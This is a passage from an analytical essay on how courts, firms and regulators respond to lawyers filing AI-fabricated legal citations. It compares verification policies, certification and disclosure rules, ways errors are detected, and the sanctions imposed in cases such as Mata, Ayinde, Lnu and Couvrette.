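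There is still a good case for treating careful firms more gently. If a firm faces the same penalty whether or not it tried to prevent the error, its managers may see little reason to try. This argument is weaker when prevention works, because a firm that checks well will have fewer errors to be penalized for. The argument is stronger for what a firm does after an error. Butler Snow paid outside lawyers to examine its team's earlier filings and gave the results to the court. A firm that expected another penalty for every mistake such an audit uncovered would have a strong reason not to commission one.

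Courts could ask for evidence that a firm was using its policy before the error. This would reduce the reward for merely having a written policy, without punishing careful firms. In Butler Snow's case that evidence was mixed. The audit found no other fabrications, which suggests that the team's citations were usually sound. But nobody in Lunsford's group had requested permission under the firm's rule in nearly two years, while his deputy was using ChatGPT for work. Manasco recorded Lunsford's statement about the requests but drew no conclusion from it.

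### What the English court asked of leaders

Senior judges in England have said they will look directly at what leaders did. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a two-judge Divisional Court of the High Court considered two cases in which lawyers had put false citations before a court.

The first began with a homeless man's claim against a London council. In England, solicitors often deal with the client while barristers draft the legal arguments and present them in court. Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor who ran Haringey Law Centre, hired Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister. Forey cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI, but the court thought she had either used it or included the fake cases deliberately.

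The law centre, an overstretched charity, did not normally check barristers' citations. When the council's solicitor wrote that the cases could not be found, Forey drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". She asked for someone at the law centre to review it. Amadigwe told his paralegal, Sunnelah Hussain, to change "me" and "I" to "we" and send it. The court found that Hussain had done nothing wrong, because she had passed every question to the right person and followed instructions.

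In the second case, a solicitor relied on legal research by his client, who was suing a bank for £89.4 million. The client had used AI tools, among other sources. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One was a fake decision attributed to the judge handling the application.

The judges listed warnings that the profession's bodies had published since 2023 and concluded that guidance on its own was "insufficient". They called for "practical and effective measures" from regulators and from leaders such as managing partners and heads of chambers (groups of barristers who share an office and staff). These measures must ensure that everyone who provides legal services understands and meets their duties when using AI. In future hearings of this kind, the court will ask whether leaders have fulfilled their responsibilities.

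The judges did not say which measures would be good enough. They sent the judgment to the Bar Council, the Law Society and the Council of the Inns of Court, and asked them to consider urgently what else to do. They also referred the lawyers to their regulators with specific questions, including whether the people training Forey had met the requirements for supervising her and allocating her work, and how Amadigwe had satisfied himself that Forey was competent for the job. Forey said that nobody had checked her written work during the second half of her training. Her chambers disputed that her supervision was inadequate.

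By then, Amadigwe had told everyone at the law centre to check all citations from barristers. It is harder to tell whether other leaders acted. Lee's British tracker is little help, because some entries predate the judgment and most involve self-represented litigants, who have no managing partner.

The English approach could address the incentive problem better than a shared fine, because judges who ask what a leader did can also ask whether anyone followed the policy. But if they accept a copy of the policy as a sufficient answer, English firms will have the same reason to produce paperwork.

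### From a paper policy to a working one

Several organisations rewrote their rules after a failure. The table compares the checks they described.

| Policy | When the check applies | Who does it | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler Snow, 2023 | After permitted use of AI | Not specified | None mentioned |
| Butler Snow, new protocol | Every court filing | Not specified | None mentioned |
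| Fisher Patterson, policy in development | When its lawyers act as local counsel or co-counsel | The firm's own lawyer | None mentioned |
| Haringey Law Centre, new rule | Every citation from a barrister | Law centre staff | None mentioned |
| Judge Wingate's chambers, new rule | Every draft opinion | An independent reviewer | Printed verification of each cited case |

Cooper, the local counsel in the Lexos case, works at Fisher Patterson. The firm also adopted a general AI policy. Its lawyers need the client's consent and a supervising lawyer's permission to use generative AI, and whoever writes the document must verify the results. Cooper had no idea that Seth had used ChatGPT, so this policy would not have helped him, but the rule for local counsel would have, because it requires a check of every citation, whatever its source. Robinson gave Cooper credit for both the policy and the rule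 when she set his fine.

The new rules are better mainly because they don't depend on anyone admitting to AI use. Everyone can see that a brief is about to go to court, even though a colleague may not know how a paragraph was written. The check also has to come after the last edit, because even a perfect check of Cranford's first drafts would have missed Reeves's additions.

Exceptions need particular care. Butler Snow excused its group leaders from asking permission, and both judges' chambers issued orders without the usual review. A firm cannot always avoid rushed filings, but it can decide in advance who will check them at short notice and tell its lawyers to cite fewer cases or ask for more time if nobody is free. Otherwise the person with the deadline will decide whether to skip the check.

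Managers also need a way to find out whether people follow the rule. Of the rules in the table, only Wingate's has an obvious record to inspect, though someone can print a case without reading it. A managing partner could choose a recent filing at random each month, ask who checked it, and open a few of the cited pages with that person. This would take perhaps an hour and would also show whether the checker had enough time to do the job.

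## Requiring proof that the check was done

A managing partner can pick a recent filing and ask who checked it. A judge usually has only the brief, and the signature on it looks the same whether or not anyone opened the sources. Courts have therefore begun to demand some evidence of the check. From weakest to strongest, they could ask for:

1. nothing new, only a reminder to check AI output
2. disclosure that someone used AI
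3. a certificate that someone verified the citations
4. a certificate naming who checked them and how
5. links to every authority, or copies of them
6. a record of the check, which the firm keeps and a judge can inspect

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas (2025) issued a reminder, General Order 2025-04, which restates Rule 11 and cautions lawyers and self-represented litigants against filing AI-drafted papers without checking them. The order might alert people who didn't know that AI can invent cases, but it doesn't help a judge tell whether a brief was checked.

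### From standing orders to general rules

The first certificates came from standing orders, which set requirements for every case before a particular judge. In May 2023, a few weeks before Castel fined the *Mata* lawyers, Judge Brantley Starr in northern Texas told lawyers to certify either that AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked the AI-drafted text against printed reports or a traditional legal database. Other judges followed with their own versions.

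That November the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a similar certificate for all filings. Filers would have had to certify either that they had not used generative AI for drafting or that all generated text had been "reviewed for accuracy and approved by a human" (Strench, 2023). Lawyers objected that existing rules were enough, and the court dropped the plan in 2024.

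The Tenth Circuit, which covers the Kansas, Wyoming and Oklahoma courts that sanctioned the lawyers in *Lexos*, *Wadsworth* and *Mattox*, has now adopted a certification rule. It proposed the rule in September and would be the first of the 13 federal appeals courts to have one, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that the court posted the final rule on 20 November. From the start of 2027, lawyers and self-represented litigants who use AI must certify that a human verified all cited authorities and quotations. If they don't, the court can treat the affected issue as waived, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or impose a fine, among other penalties.

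Several states have acted too, mostly with rules that apply whether or not anyone used AI.

| Rule | Status | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, Rule 2.515(d)(2) | In force since 15 June 2026 | The signer represents that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited" |
| Texas, Rule 13(c)(1) | Proposed on 26 June 2026 | The signer represents having verified the filing's accuracy |
| California, comment on Rule 3.3 | Proposed; second comment period closed on 6 August 2026 | The lawyer must verify that authorities exist and are accurate |
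| California, SB 574 | Became law on 30 September 2026 | A responsible attorney must have personally verified every citation |

The Supreme Court of Texas expected its rule to take effect on 1 October, after a public comment period in which it could still change the text. In October, Demir still described both the Texas rule and the California comment as proposals.

Connecticut's rule is narrower. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that the state's judges require filers to independently verify any AI-generated citations, legal authorities and evidence, and threaten sanctions that would end the case.

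### What the signer actually promises

The Florida and Texas rules require different promises from the signer, though they look alike. The Supreme Court of Florida (2026), in No. SC2026-0673, added a promise about the authorities themselves, so a signer who carefully checks every case but misses a fake one has made a false representation, while one who checks nothing and happens to be right has not. Elsewhere in the Florida rule, signers represent only "to the best of" their knowledge that there are good grounds for the document, which protects honest mistakes. The new clause has no such qualification, but judges can still be lenient about an honest mistake because under the rule they "may" impose sanctions.

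In Texas the promise is about the signer's own conduct. The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) would have signers represent that they reviewed the filing and "verified its accuracy", which includes making sure that nobody invented the citations, quotations or holdings. A lawyer who checked nothing would break this promise even if every citation turned out to be correct. Under the existing Texas rule, a signature certifies that the signer has read the document. LoDuca could have truthfully certified that he had read his March filing in *Mata*, so the change from "read" to "verified" is an improvement.

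A matching Texas rule for appeals adds "record citations", meaning references to the evidence in the case. It would cover a brief like the one Aarons filed in New Mexico, which included invented police witnesses. The Texas court also instructs judges to try lesser penalties before striking a filing or dismissing a case, or to explain why lesser penalties would not be enough.

The rules vary in how well they cover misrepresented authorities. Florida's phrase "accurately cited" could mean only that the names, volume and page are right, or also that the case supports the point. Texas covers fabricated holdings but explicitly excludes disputes about how to interpret a real case. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the clearest wording, requiring lawyers to ensure that no authority is "fabricated,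 misstated, or taken out of context".

That comment would help with the difficulty Manasco had in Alabama, where the duty of candour covered only knowing falsehoods. If the duty includes verification, failing to verify is itself a breach. But the proposal puts the requirement in a comment explaining the rule, not in the rule itself, so a judge might still decide that the rule prohibits only knowing falsehoods.

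California's legislature acted separately. According to the official summary on CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) page, a court filing may not contain any citation that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally verified". An earlier version required "the attorney" to have "personally read and verified" each one. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) calls the amendment slight, but both changes could matter. Replacing "the" with "an" suggests that one responsible lawyer can check for the whole team, which would avoid paying several people to read the same case. Dropping "read" leaves room for a lawyer to argue that a database lookup was enough, and a lookup would miss most citations that misrepresent what an authority says.

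### Should filers disclose AI use?

California and Florida differ on disclosure of AI use. California's SB 574 requires lawyers to tell the court when they use generative AI for documents they submit, according to California Courts Newsroom's *Use AI?* (2026). ComplexDiscovery quotes the bill as covering "all documents submitted to the court". Florida's Supreme Court has barred the state's other courts from requiring disclosure or their own AI certificates. Several had already done so, and the Supreme Court considered their orders reasonable but wanted a single rule to replace them. Florida judges may still warn people about AI and punish inaccurate filings.

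Florida has the better argument. A judge can learn from a disclosure which tool a lawyer used, but not whether anyone checked the result. While few lawyers use AI, disclosure may help a judge decide which briefs to examine closely. Once most lawyers do, nearly every brief will carry the same notice, and it will no longer help the judge tell careful briefs from careless ones. The signer may also not know what to disclose. When Cranford filed the Butler Snow motions, he did not know that his supervisor's citations came from ChatGPT.

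*Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings* (Wang, 2025), issued by a Colorado judge, addresses that last problem. It requires a certificate with every filing, stating whether AI helped draft it, and everyone who contributed to the drafting must sign. If any of them used AI, each must certify that the filer or another human reviewed the AI-drafted language for accuracy and that all the citations refer to real authorities. Under this order, Reeves would have had to sign alongside Cranford, and Seth alongside his colleagues in *Lexos*. Reeves and Seth would each have had to mention ChatGPT or sign a statement he knew to be false.

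The order has a gap, though, because Wang's sample certificate for filings made without AI says only that nobody used it. A lawyer who copies a bad citation from an old brief can sign that honestly. The court also cannot tell a false certificate from a true one by reading it, but it can see at once when one is missing and may strike the filing until the lawyer supplies it.

### Two approaches abroad

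The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, bars the use of generative AI to produce the content of affidavits and witness statements, which must state that it was not used for that purpose. Under the same rules, Practice Note SC Gen 23, in effect since February 2025, lawyers may use AI for written submissions, but the author must verify in the document itself that the authorities exist, are accurate and are relevant to the case. The author cannot rely solely on an AI tool for this verification. Asking ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, as Schwartz did, would not satisfy this last condition, which is one of the few rules anywhere that restrict how a person checks.

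In England, the High Court did not introduce a certificate in response to the false citations in *Ayinde*. It relied on lawyers' existing duties and promised to look at what their leaders had done. However, under an older practice in the Court of Appeal, the appellant's lawyers file copies of the authorities that both sides will rely on before a hearing, usually no more than ten, with the relevant passages marked. The practice is meant to save the judges time, but it also makes fabrication difficult because lawyers cannot copy and mark a case they cannot find.

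### The argument over certificates

The main objection to a certificate is that lawyers have already given one. A critique in the Texas Lawbook called the Fifth Circuit's planned amendment "largely redundant" and warned of satellite litigation, meaning disputes about the certificate instead of the case. Lawyers could argue, for example, about whether a grammar tool counts as generative AI. In a comment to the Fifth Circuit (2024), Peter Winders of the firm Carlton Fields objected that the amendment did not address the technology's "fundamental dangers".

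The record largely supports the complaint about redundancy. All five *Lexos* lawyers certified under Rule 11 that they had made a reasonable inquiry into the law, though none had. Judges also had plenty of power to impose sanctions without a special certificate. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), the Tenth Circuit ruled against a self-represented litigant and added that it would alternatively have dismissed the appeal as a sanction for misusing AI.

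A more specific certificate may not help either. In *Mata*, the judge questioned particular cases and ordered LoDuca to address them in an affidavit. LoDuca had good reason to be careful, but he still relied on what Schwartz had written for him, and the affidavit he signed attached text from ChatGPT as the decisions.

Christopher Wolpert, the Tenth Circuit's clerk, acknowledged to Reuters that lawyers already had to check their filings. According to InternetUA, he said the court kept receiving AI-generated material from people who hadn't done so. Although adding another certificate when the first was ignored is a little odd, supporters can say the new one is harder to ignore. Rule 11 requires an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances", so a busy lawyer can decide that trusting a colleague was reasonable. A lawyer who has to state that a human verified every citation has much less room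 to make that excuse.

Supporters also say that a certificate prompts people to check. A form that Seth had to complete on the filing date might have reminded him to verify his citations, which he said he had meant to do. The effect probably fades with repetition, because lawyers keep templates, and a certificate already in the template takes no thought. It also depends on the lawyer seeing the words. In Florida and Texas, the promise is in the rule and lawyers make it by signing, so nothing new appears on the page.

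The certificate would also remove the excuse of ignorance, but this is a weaker benefit. It would help with novices and self-represented litigants, who might first learn from it that AI invents cases. Reeves, however, already knew that and had ignored his own firm's warnings.

The best argument for certificates is that they make it easier to punish lawyers who don't check. A lawyer who signs a brief without checking it may sincerely believe that the cases are real, which is why Castel and Manasco had to work so hard to establish bad faith. But a lawyer who opened none of the cases and certifies having opened them all knows that the statement is false. That makes bad faith much easier to prove, and the statement could also breach the duty of candour. Florida's version loses most of this advantage because it covers only the authorities, which a careless signer can honestly believe exist.

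Requiring certification may also encourage cover-ups, because a lawyer who has certified a check that never happened has more to lose by confessing.

A certificate that states who did the check and how would be harder to sign without thinking. It might state, for example, that "Maria Lopez opened each cited case on Westlaw on 3 March and read the cited pages". The signer would have to find out whether that was true, and a judge could question Lopez. Wang's sample wording is less specific. It names the AI tool and states that "counsel of record" manually reviewed all the authorities, but not which lawyer did so or whether the review involved more than looking them up.

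### Making the filer produce the source

Shay Elbaum has proposed that lawyers and self-represented litigants attach a copy of every unpublished case they cite, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). An unpublished decision is often public, but the court has not selected it for its official reports. It therefore has no volume and page number, and readers have to look for it in a commercial database or the court's own files. If they can't find it, they may assume that their database is incomplete. Schwartz gave this explanation for his failure to find *Varghese*.

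A lawyer can write "I read this case" without having read it. Attaching a copy of the case takes a few minutes if the case exists, but if it doesn't, the lawyer would have to forge an opinion. Requiring the copy also works on careless lawyers, even if they forget their duty or don't take a certificate seriously, because whoever assembles the attachments will notice that one is missing.

In *Mata*, Castel's demand for copies didn't stop LoDuca from filing fabricated opinions, but they were so incoherent that they helped expose the fabrication. Current models could write a far more convincing opinion, so copies are less reliable evidence than they were in 2023. A link to a court's website or a public database is better evidence because the filer doesn't control what the judge finds there. Copies are still useful for decisions available only behind a paywall.

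The extra work is moderate for a law firm. Suppose a brief cites 40 cases, 10 of them unpublished, and each case takes three minutes to download and attach. Elbaum's rule would add half an hour of work and, at 12 pages per case, 120 pages to the filing. Attaching all 40 would take two hours and add 480 pages. Someone who has read the cases will already have most of them open, so the work should take less time than this. The other side and the judge's staff would also save the time they now spend looking for the cases.

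Self-represented litigants could find it harder to comply, particularly if a case is available only in a paid database. A court could accept a free link instead, or let them ask the clerk for a copy. Even without such help, the rule would mostly prevent people from citing cases they have never seen. Someone who knows an unpublished case only because another decision discusses it can cite that decision instead.

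Elbaum's proposal would miss some fabrications. *Varghese* was cited to a volume and page of the Federal Reporter, as published cases are, so the rule would not have applied to it. Limiting the rule to unpublished cases makes sense if the aim is to help readers, who can look up a published citation in a minute. But that limit does less to make filers check their citations, since the lawyers in *Mata* could have looked up *Varghese* just as quickly and didn't do it properly.

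Attaching copies does even less about misrepresented authorities, which appear in about 42% of the matters in the public tracker that Demir cites. A lawyer can download a real decision without reading it, and software can attach it automatically. Marking the supporting passage, as the English courts require, would help because somebody has to look at the opinion to find it, and the judge can immediately see if the marked sentence doesn't support the claim. Marking would take much longer than attaching the file, but a lawyer who properly checks the citation has to find the passage anyway. Neither copies nor marked passages would show that a later court had overruled the case.

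The strongest evidence would be a record made during the check and kept afterwards, like an auditor's working papers. It could list each citation, who opened it and when, and the passage they relied on. The closest example among these rules is Judge Wingate's requirement that his own staff keep printed verification of every cited case. Lawyers might fill in a list only after a judge asked for it, but research services could supply logs of when a user opened each case, which would be much harder to fake. Lawyers would reasonably object that such a record could reveal their strategy to the other side. A judge could address this by inspecting the record privately, and only after someone had found a false citation.

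### One unchecked brief under each rule

Suppose a partner adds three citations from ChatGPT to a brief. The first is an invented case with a Federal Reporter citation, the second an invented unpublished case, and the third a real decision that held the opposite of what the brief says. A junior lawyer signs and files the brief without checking anything or knowing that the partner used ChatGPT. Both lawyers are careless, but neither would knowingly write something false.

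| What the court requires | Where someone would have to stop |
|---|---|
| A general reminder | Nowhere |
| Disclosure of AI use by the signer | Nowhere, because the junior doesn't know about it |
| Florida's representation | Nowhere, because the junior believes the cases exist |
| Texas's representation | At the signature, but only if the junior remembers what signing means |
| A verification certificate only for AI-assisted filings | Nowhere, because the junior doesn't think it applies |
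| Wang's certificate | When the partner has to sign |
| A certificate naming the checker, for every filing | When the junior has no name to enter |
| Copies of unpublished cases | At the second citation |
| Copies of, or links to, every case | At the first and second citations |
| Copies with the supporting passage marked | At all three citations |
| A record of each check, completed before filing | At the first blank entry |

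The junior who stops at the second citation would probably look up the other two as well, so a rule that covers only some errors can still lead someone to find the rest.

If the junior will sign anything, the certificates stop nobody, and the junior can fill in the record with checks that never took place. The requirement for links still stops the brief at both invented cases, because there is no page to link to. The third citation would get through with a link to the real decision, and the judge or the other side would have to read the decision to discover that it says the opposite of what the brief claims.

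## Catching unchecked work and setting penalties

In a lawsuit, the person with the best reason to open a brief's sources and read them is the opposing lawyer.

### Who finds the errors

Avianca's lawyers exposed the invented cases in *Mata*, and Boies Schiller found the errors in Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Johnson's lawyers pointed out all five false citations and suggested that AI might have produced them, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. Opposing lawyers have to read a brief closely to answer it. They know the subject, they benefit if the other side's argument fails, and they can report the problem to a judge who can act on it.

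Opposing lawyers can sometimes get paid for catching unchecked work. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a July 2026 case in which a Texas bankruptcy judge made a lawyer and his clients pay nearly $30,000 in legal fees over motions that contained invented authority. The other side's lawyers had recorded 44.6 hours of work.

Most written work never gets a reader like this. An internal memo usually goes to colleagues who hope it is right and gain nothing by finding a mistake.

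Even in court, an opponent's motive to find errors isn't always enough to expose them. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees in Mississippi, both sides filed citations that AI had invented, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an asylum appeal in the Ninth Circuit, the US government did not point out two invented cases in the asylum seekers' opening brief. One of the asylum seekers' own lawyers found them while preparing for the hearing, and the judges found further problems.

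Judges and their clerks are therefore a second check. In a Michigan immigration case, the judge looked for *Taylor v. Hott*, a decision the government had cited, and found an unrelated case about commercial arbitration. But judges can miss errors too. Charlotin lists a California appeal, *H.C. v. Contreras*, in which he attributes AI use to both a lawyer and a judge. The appeals court reversed the judgment.

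Outside volunteers mostly find decisions about bad filings rather than the filings themselves. Of the 50 most recent entries in Charlotin's database on 30 May 2026, more than 20 credited an outside contributor. A judge or an opponent can use these finds to learn that a lawyer has made bad filings before. Charlotin has also built an automated reference checker, PelAIkan, which he offers to demonstrate to interested users. Software like this could check every filing, including those no opponent has a reason to examine.

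### Does an opponent have to look?

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court came close to saying that lawyers should check their opponents' filings. The plaintiff's lawyer drafted two briefs, used ChatGPT to "enhance" them, checked the results for errors with other AI tools, and filed the enhanced versions without reading them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer’s Duty*, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. The judges discovered this themselves and ordered the lawyer to pay the court $10,000.

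The defendants also asked for their legal fees. The court refused because their lawyers had not reported the false quotations and seemed not to have noticed them until the court raised the issue. LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) suggests this may be the first decision to touch on whether lawyers have a duty to detect and report an opponent's fake citations.

The Bloomberg Government commentary treats detection as a duty, but the decision does not. The court did not penalize the defendants' lawyers, and it still awarded their clients the ordinary costs of the appeal. It had a second reason to refuse the fees, since the defendants had never said how much they had spent.

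The narrower reading is also a better rule. If lawyers had a duty to check the other side's brief, honest clients would pay for two sets of checks, and a lawyer who missed a fake and found it later would have a reason to keep quiet. The prospect of recovering fees encourages opponents to look without creating either problem. In federal court, they also have a reason to act before the judge does, because a judge who raises Rule 11 unprompted cannot award legal fees under it, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) noted in *Lexos*.

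### From a warning to a suspension

In *Lexos*, Robinson surveyed earlier cases and found that most judges had ordered payments of between $500 and $31,000. The $31,000 was compensation that two law firms had to pay the other side in *Lacey v. State Farm*. Several of the fines Manasco listed in *Johnson v. Dunn* were $1,000.

Some later penalties have been much larger. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each over more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations. It also made them pay their opponents' full legal fees for the appeal and double the usual costs, according to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes an Alabama order for $55,597 in fees, though that lawyer had caused other problems, such as twice failing to request a jury properly.

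In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon family's dispute over a winery, two lawyers had to pay $110,000 in fines and fees, most of it for the opponents' fees. The judge called the case a "notorious outlier", according to the ABA Journal. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* reports that the judge calculated the lead lawyer's $15,500 fine with a formula based on the number of fake cases and quotations. The briefs contained 15 fake cases and eight fabricated quotations, which would fit a rate of $500 per case and $1,000 per quotation. Unlike a flat fine, such a formula gives a lawyer a reason to check every citation.

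Many filers pay nothing, although large awards get the headlines. Only five of the 50 most recent entries in Charlotin's May snapshot recorded a sum of money. Two of the 20 entries that involved lawyers did, although some of the other cases were still pending.

Judges can also remove lawyers from a case. In *Withers*, the judge removed both sides' lawyers, four in all, and barred the two out-of-state lawyers from appearing in her district for two years.

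Penalties for a lawyer's conduct can also hurt the client. The *Couvrette* judge permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims, partly because one of them may have helped to produce the fakes. Ars Technica's *Lawyer sets new standard for abuse of AI; judge tosses case* (2026) reports that a New York judge ended a case in February 2026 after a lawyer, Steven Feldman, repeatedly answered requests for corrections with documents containing more fake citations. In *Lexos*, Robinson struck out the faulty citations and would not let the lawyers replace them, which left the brief with three case citations and no authority specific to the dispute. Such penalties give clients a strong reason to ask how their lawyers work, but are harsh on a client who knew nothing about the AI use. Manasco declined to sanction Dunn for that reason.

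Suspension affects a lawyer's whole practice. In April, California Courts Newsroom's *AI Hallucinations Put Three California Lawyers In State Bar Crosshairs* (2026) reported that two lawyers faced disciplinary charges over AI-assisted research and that a third had accepted conditions including a short suspension.

### Not checking, and lying about it

The *Lnu* judges explained why they chose such a severe penalty. Mike Sethi had signed the briefs, but unlicensed law graduates had written the legal arguments. He and his colleague William Rounds told the court they did not normally check the graduates' citations. The judges called this "an extraordinary confession" and noted that the arrangement might also have broken California's rules on supervising nonlawyers.

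When Rounds found the two invented cases, Sethi told the court that they were "typographical errors" and offered two real cases with similar names. Neither supported what the brief had said. At the hearing, Rounds said that AI "was not used", then conceded less than two minutes later that it was possible AI had been used.

In June 2026 the judges ordered each man to pay $2,500 and suspended both from practising before the Ninth Circuit for six months. They wrote that an apology and a full explanation at the start might have led to a lesser sanction, and that the penalty was severe because of the "repeated failure of candor".

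In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals, the Justice Department's appeals body for immigration cases, then also suspended Sethi from practice before the immigration courts, the Board itself and the Department of Homeland Security for the same six months. It made the decision a precedent on 1 October. Sethi had argued that a requirement to disclose AI use or verify citations would deal with the risk, but the Board disagreed. His firm mainly handles immigration matters, so this order probably lost him more work than the original one.

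The city of Cleveland told a federal judge that four cases in a brief by Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer, did not exist. The judge ordered her to supply copies or explain why she couldn't. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she sent 1,395 pages of case law without the four cases. At the next hearing she offered three different cases, and she admitted only under questioning that she had used AI and could not find the original four. The judge fined her $7,500.

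On 24 November 2026 Ohio's Supreme Court suspended Wilson from practice indefinitely. The four fake cases were only part of the reason. The complaint covered five client matters, and she owed more than $647,000 in judgments, most of it for malpractice in a dispute over a roof.

A six-month suspension in Ontario is similarly hard to interpret. The tribunal found that a Toronto lawyer had relied on AI-generated case law and then lied about using ChatGPT, but it had not published its reasons when *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer’s license* (Mach, 2026) reported the order in July.

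Honesty helps, but it doesn't fully explain the penalties. An Oregon firm in *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock* promptly admitted to two fake citations and took steps that satisfied the court. But in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered a lawyer to pay only $2,500, even though it found that she had failed to verify an AI-drafted brief and had not been forthcoming about it.

| Case | After the error came to light | Result |
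|---|---|---|
| *Green Building* | Firm admitted it promptly | No sanction |
| *Noland* | Lawyer admitted it and expressed remorse | $10,000 |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* | Lawyers admitted it within four days | Reprimand, removal from the case, referral to licensing bodies |
| Fifth Circuit case | Lawyer was not forthcoming | $2,500 |
| *Lnu* | Lawyers blamed typing errors and denied using AI | $2,500 each and six months' suspension |
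| *Couvrette* | Lawyers offered no explanation | $110,000 in total, and the clients lost their claims |

*Johnson v. Dunn* is unusual because its lawyers admitted their error and apologized, yet were punished more harshly than the *Mata* lawyers, who misled the judge for weeks. The *Johnson* lawyers were removed from the case and faced possible discipline, while the *Mata* lawyers shared a $5,000 fine.

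### Have fines failed?

Manasco chose these penalties because she thought fines and embarrassment did not deter lawyers. If they did, she wrote, "there would not be so many cases to cite". She wanted a sanction that would make this misuse of AI unprofitable.

Her evidence does not show that fines have failed. AI use and detection have both grown, and the record leaves out lawyers whom fines deterred. There might have been far more cases without the fines.

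Manasco's own penalties would fail the same test. In May 2026, ten months after her order, Charlotin recorded another case from the same Alabama district, *Miller v. Regions Bank*, in which a lawyer had filed four false quotations from ChatGPT. The judge removed the lawyer from the case, banned them from the court for six months and referred them to the bar. Manasco's order may still have led other lawyers to check their briefs, but nobody knows how many.

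The history of her own case is better evidence. Reeves had received repeated warnings, worked at a well-equipped firm and must have known that false citations could embarrass him, and he still didn't check. But it isn't clear that the threat of a harsher penalty would have made him check, since someone who isn't thinking about the risk at 2:45 on a Sunday morning may ignore a large penalty as easily as a small one.

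Artigliere and Hamilton (2025), in *Reasonable or Overreach?*, object that the penalties were disproportionate. The two motions were routine, the points of law were correct, and only one of the three lawyers knew about the AI use. In *Lacey*, where the facts were similar, the special master declined to penalize any individual lawyer, and in another 2025 case, *In re Martin*, the judge imposed a $5,500 fine and a training course. Artigliere and Hamilton want judges to rate each case as high, medium or low on harm, culpability, correction and candour, and the need for deterrence. They would reserve removal from a case for lawyers with high ratings.

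Manasco had already rejected one of their points. She called it "pure luck" that real cases supported the same law, and warned that a lighter penalty for being right would tempt lawyers who already feel sure of their conclusions. Her reasoning is convincing because a lawyer who skips the check can't know whether the result will be harmless. Their point about individual roles is stronger. Cranford and Lunsford should have checked, but unlike Reeves, they hadn't ignored a known risk.

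Harsh penalties could also discourage confessions. The Toronto lawyer said she had lied out of "fear of the potential consequences" and embarrassment. That is only one person's account of her own misconduct, but the incentive is real. Suppose a lawyer discovers a fake case in a brief that nobody has questioned. If there is a 10% chance that someone will notice, and the penalty would then be $30,000, staying silent has an expected cost of $3,000. A lawyer who thought only about money would confess only if confessing cost less than that. Courts that want early confessions therefore have to treat lawyers who confess very gently, as in *Green Building*, though they can still be severe with those who lie.

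Penalties also vary widely between courts. On 16 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, considered a brief that one of its judges said contained "an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations". The majority in *In re Romero* only reminded the lawyer to "exercise care and diligence". Judge Hamilton dissented, arguing for sanctions like those the court had imposed in other recent cases. On the same day, the Michigan judge only warned the government about *Taylor v. Hott*. Two days earlier, the Texas lawyer had been told to pay nearly $30,000.

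Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas, whom Artigliere and Hamilton quote, thinks many judges have overreacted. He compares missing an AI mistake to failing to catch a first-year lawyer's error. A lawyer deciding whether to check a brief cannot know if the judge who reads it will share Rodriguez's view.

### How large a penalty has to be

Whether a fine makes checking worthwhile depends on what the check costs, how likely the brief is to contain an error, and how likely that error is to lead to a penalty. For a lawyer who cares only about money, the break-even point is:

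penalty = cost of the check ÷ (chance of an error × chance that the error leads to a penalty)

If a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, spending 40 minutes looking up 40 citations costs $200, and spending four hours reading the 40 cited pages costs $1,200. Liu and colleagues found that 1.23% of one GPT-4o model's citations were false. At that rate, a brief with 40 citations has about a 40% chance of containing at least one fake. The other figures in the table are guesses, and the table assumes that each check removes every error of the kind it is meant to find.

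| Check | Cost | Chance of an error | Chance that it leads to a penalty | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up citations from a chatbot | $200 | 40% | 10% | $5,000 |
| Looking up a trusted colleague's citations | $200 | 1% | 10% | $200,000 |
| Reading the pages to find misrepresented authorities | $1,200 | 50% | 4% | $60,000 |

In the first row, a fine of $5,000, the amount in *Mata*, is just enough, but only if the 10% is the chance of paying and not merely of getting caught. If there is a 10% chance that a court writes about the error, and the filer then pays in 27% of cases (the share of American lawyer entries in Vaquill AI's October count that include a sum of money), the break-even fine rises to about $18,500.

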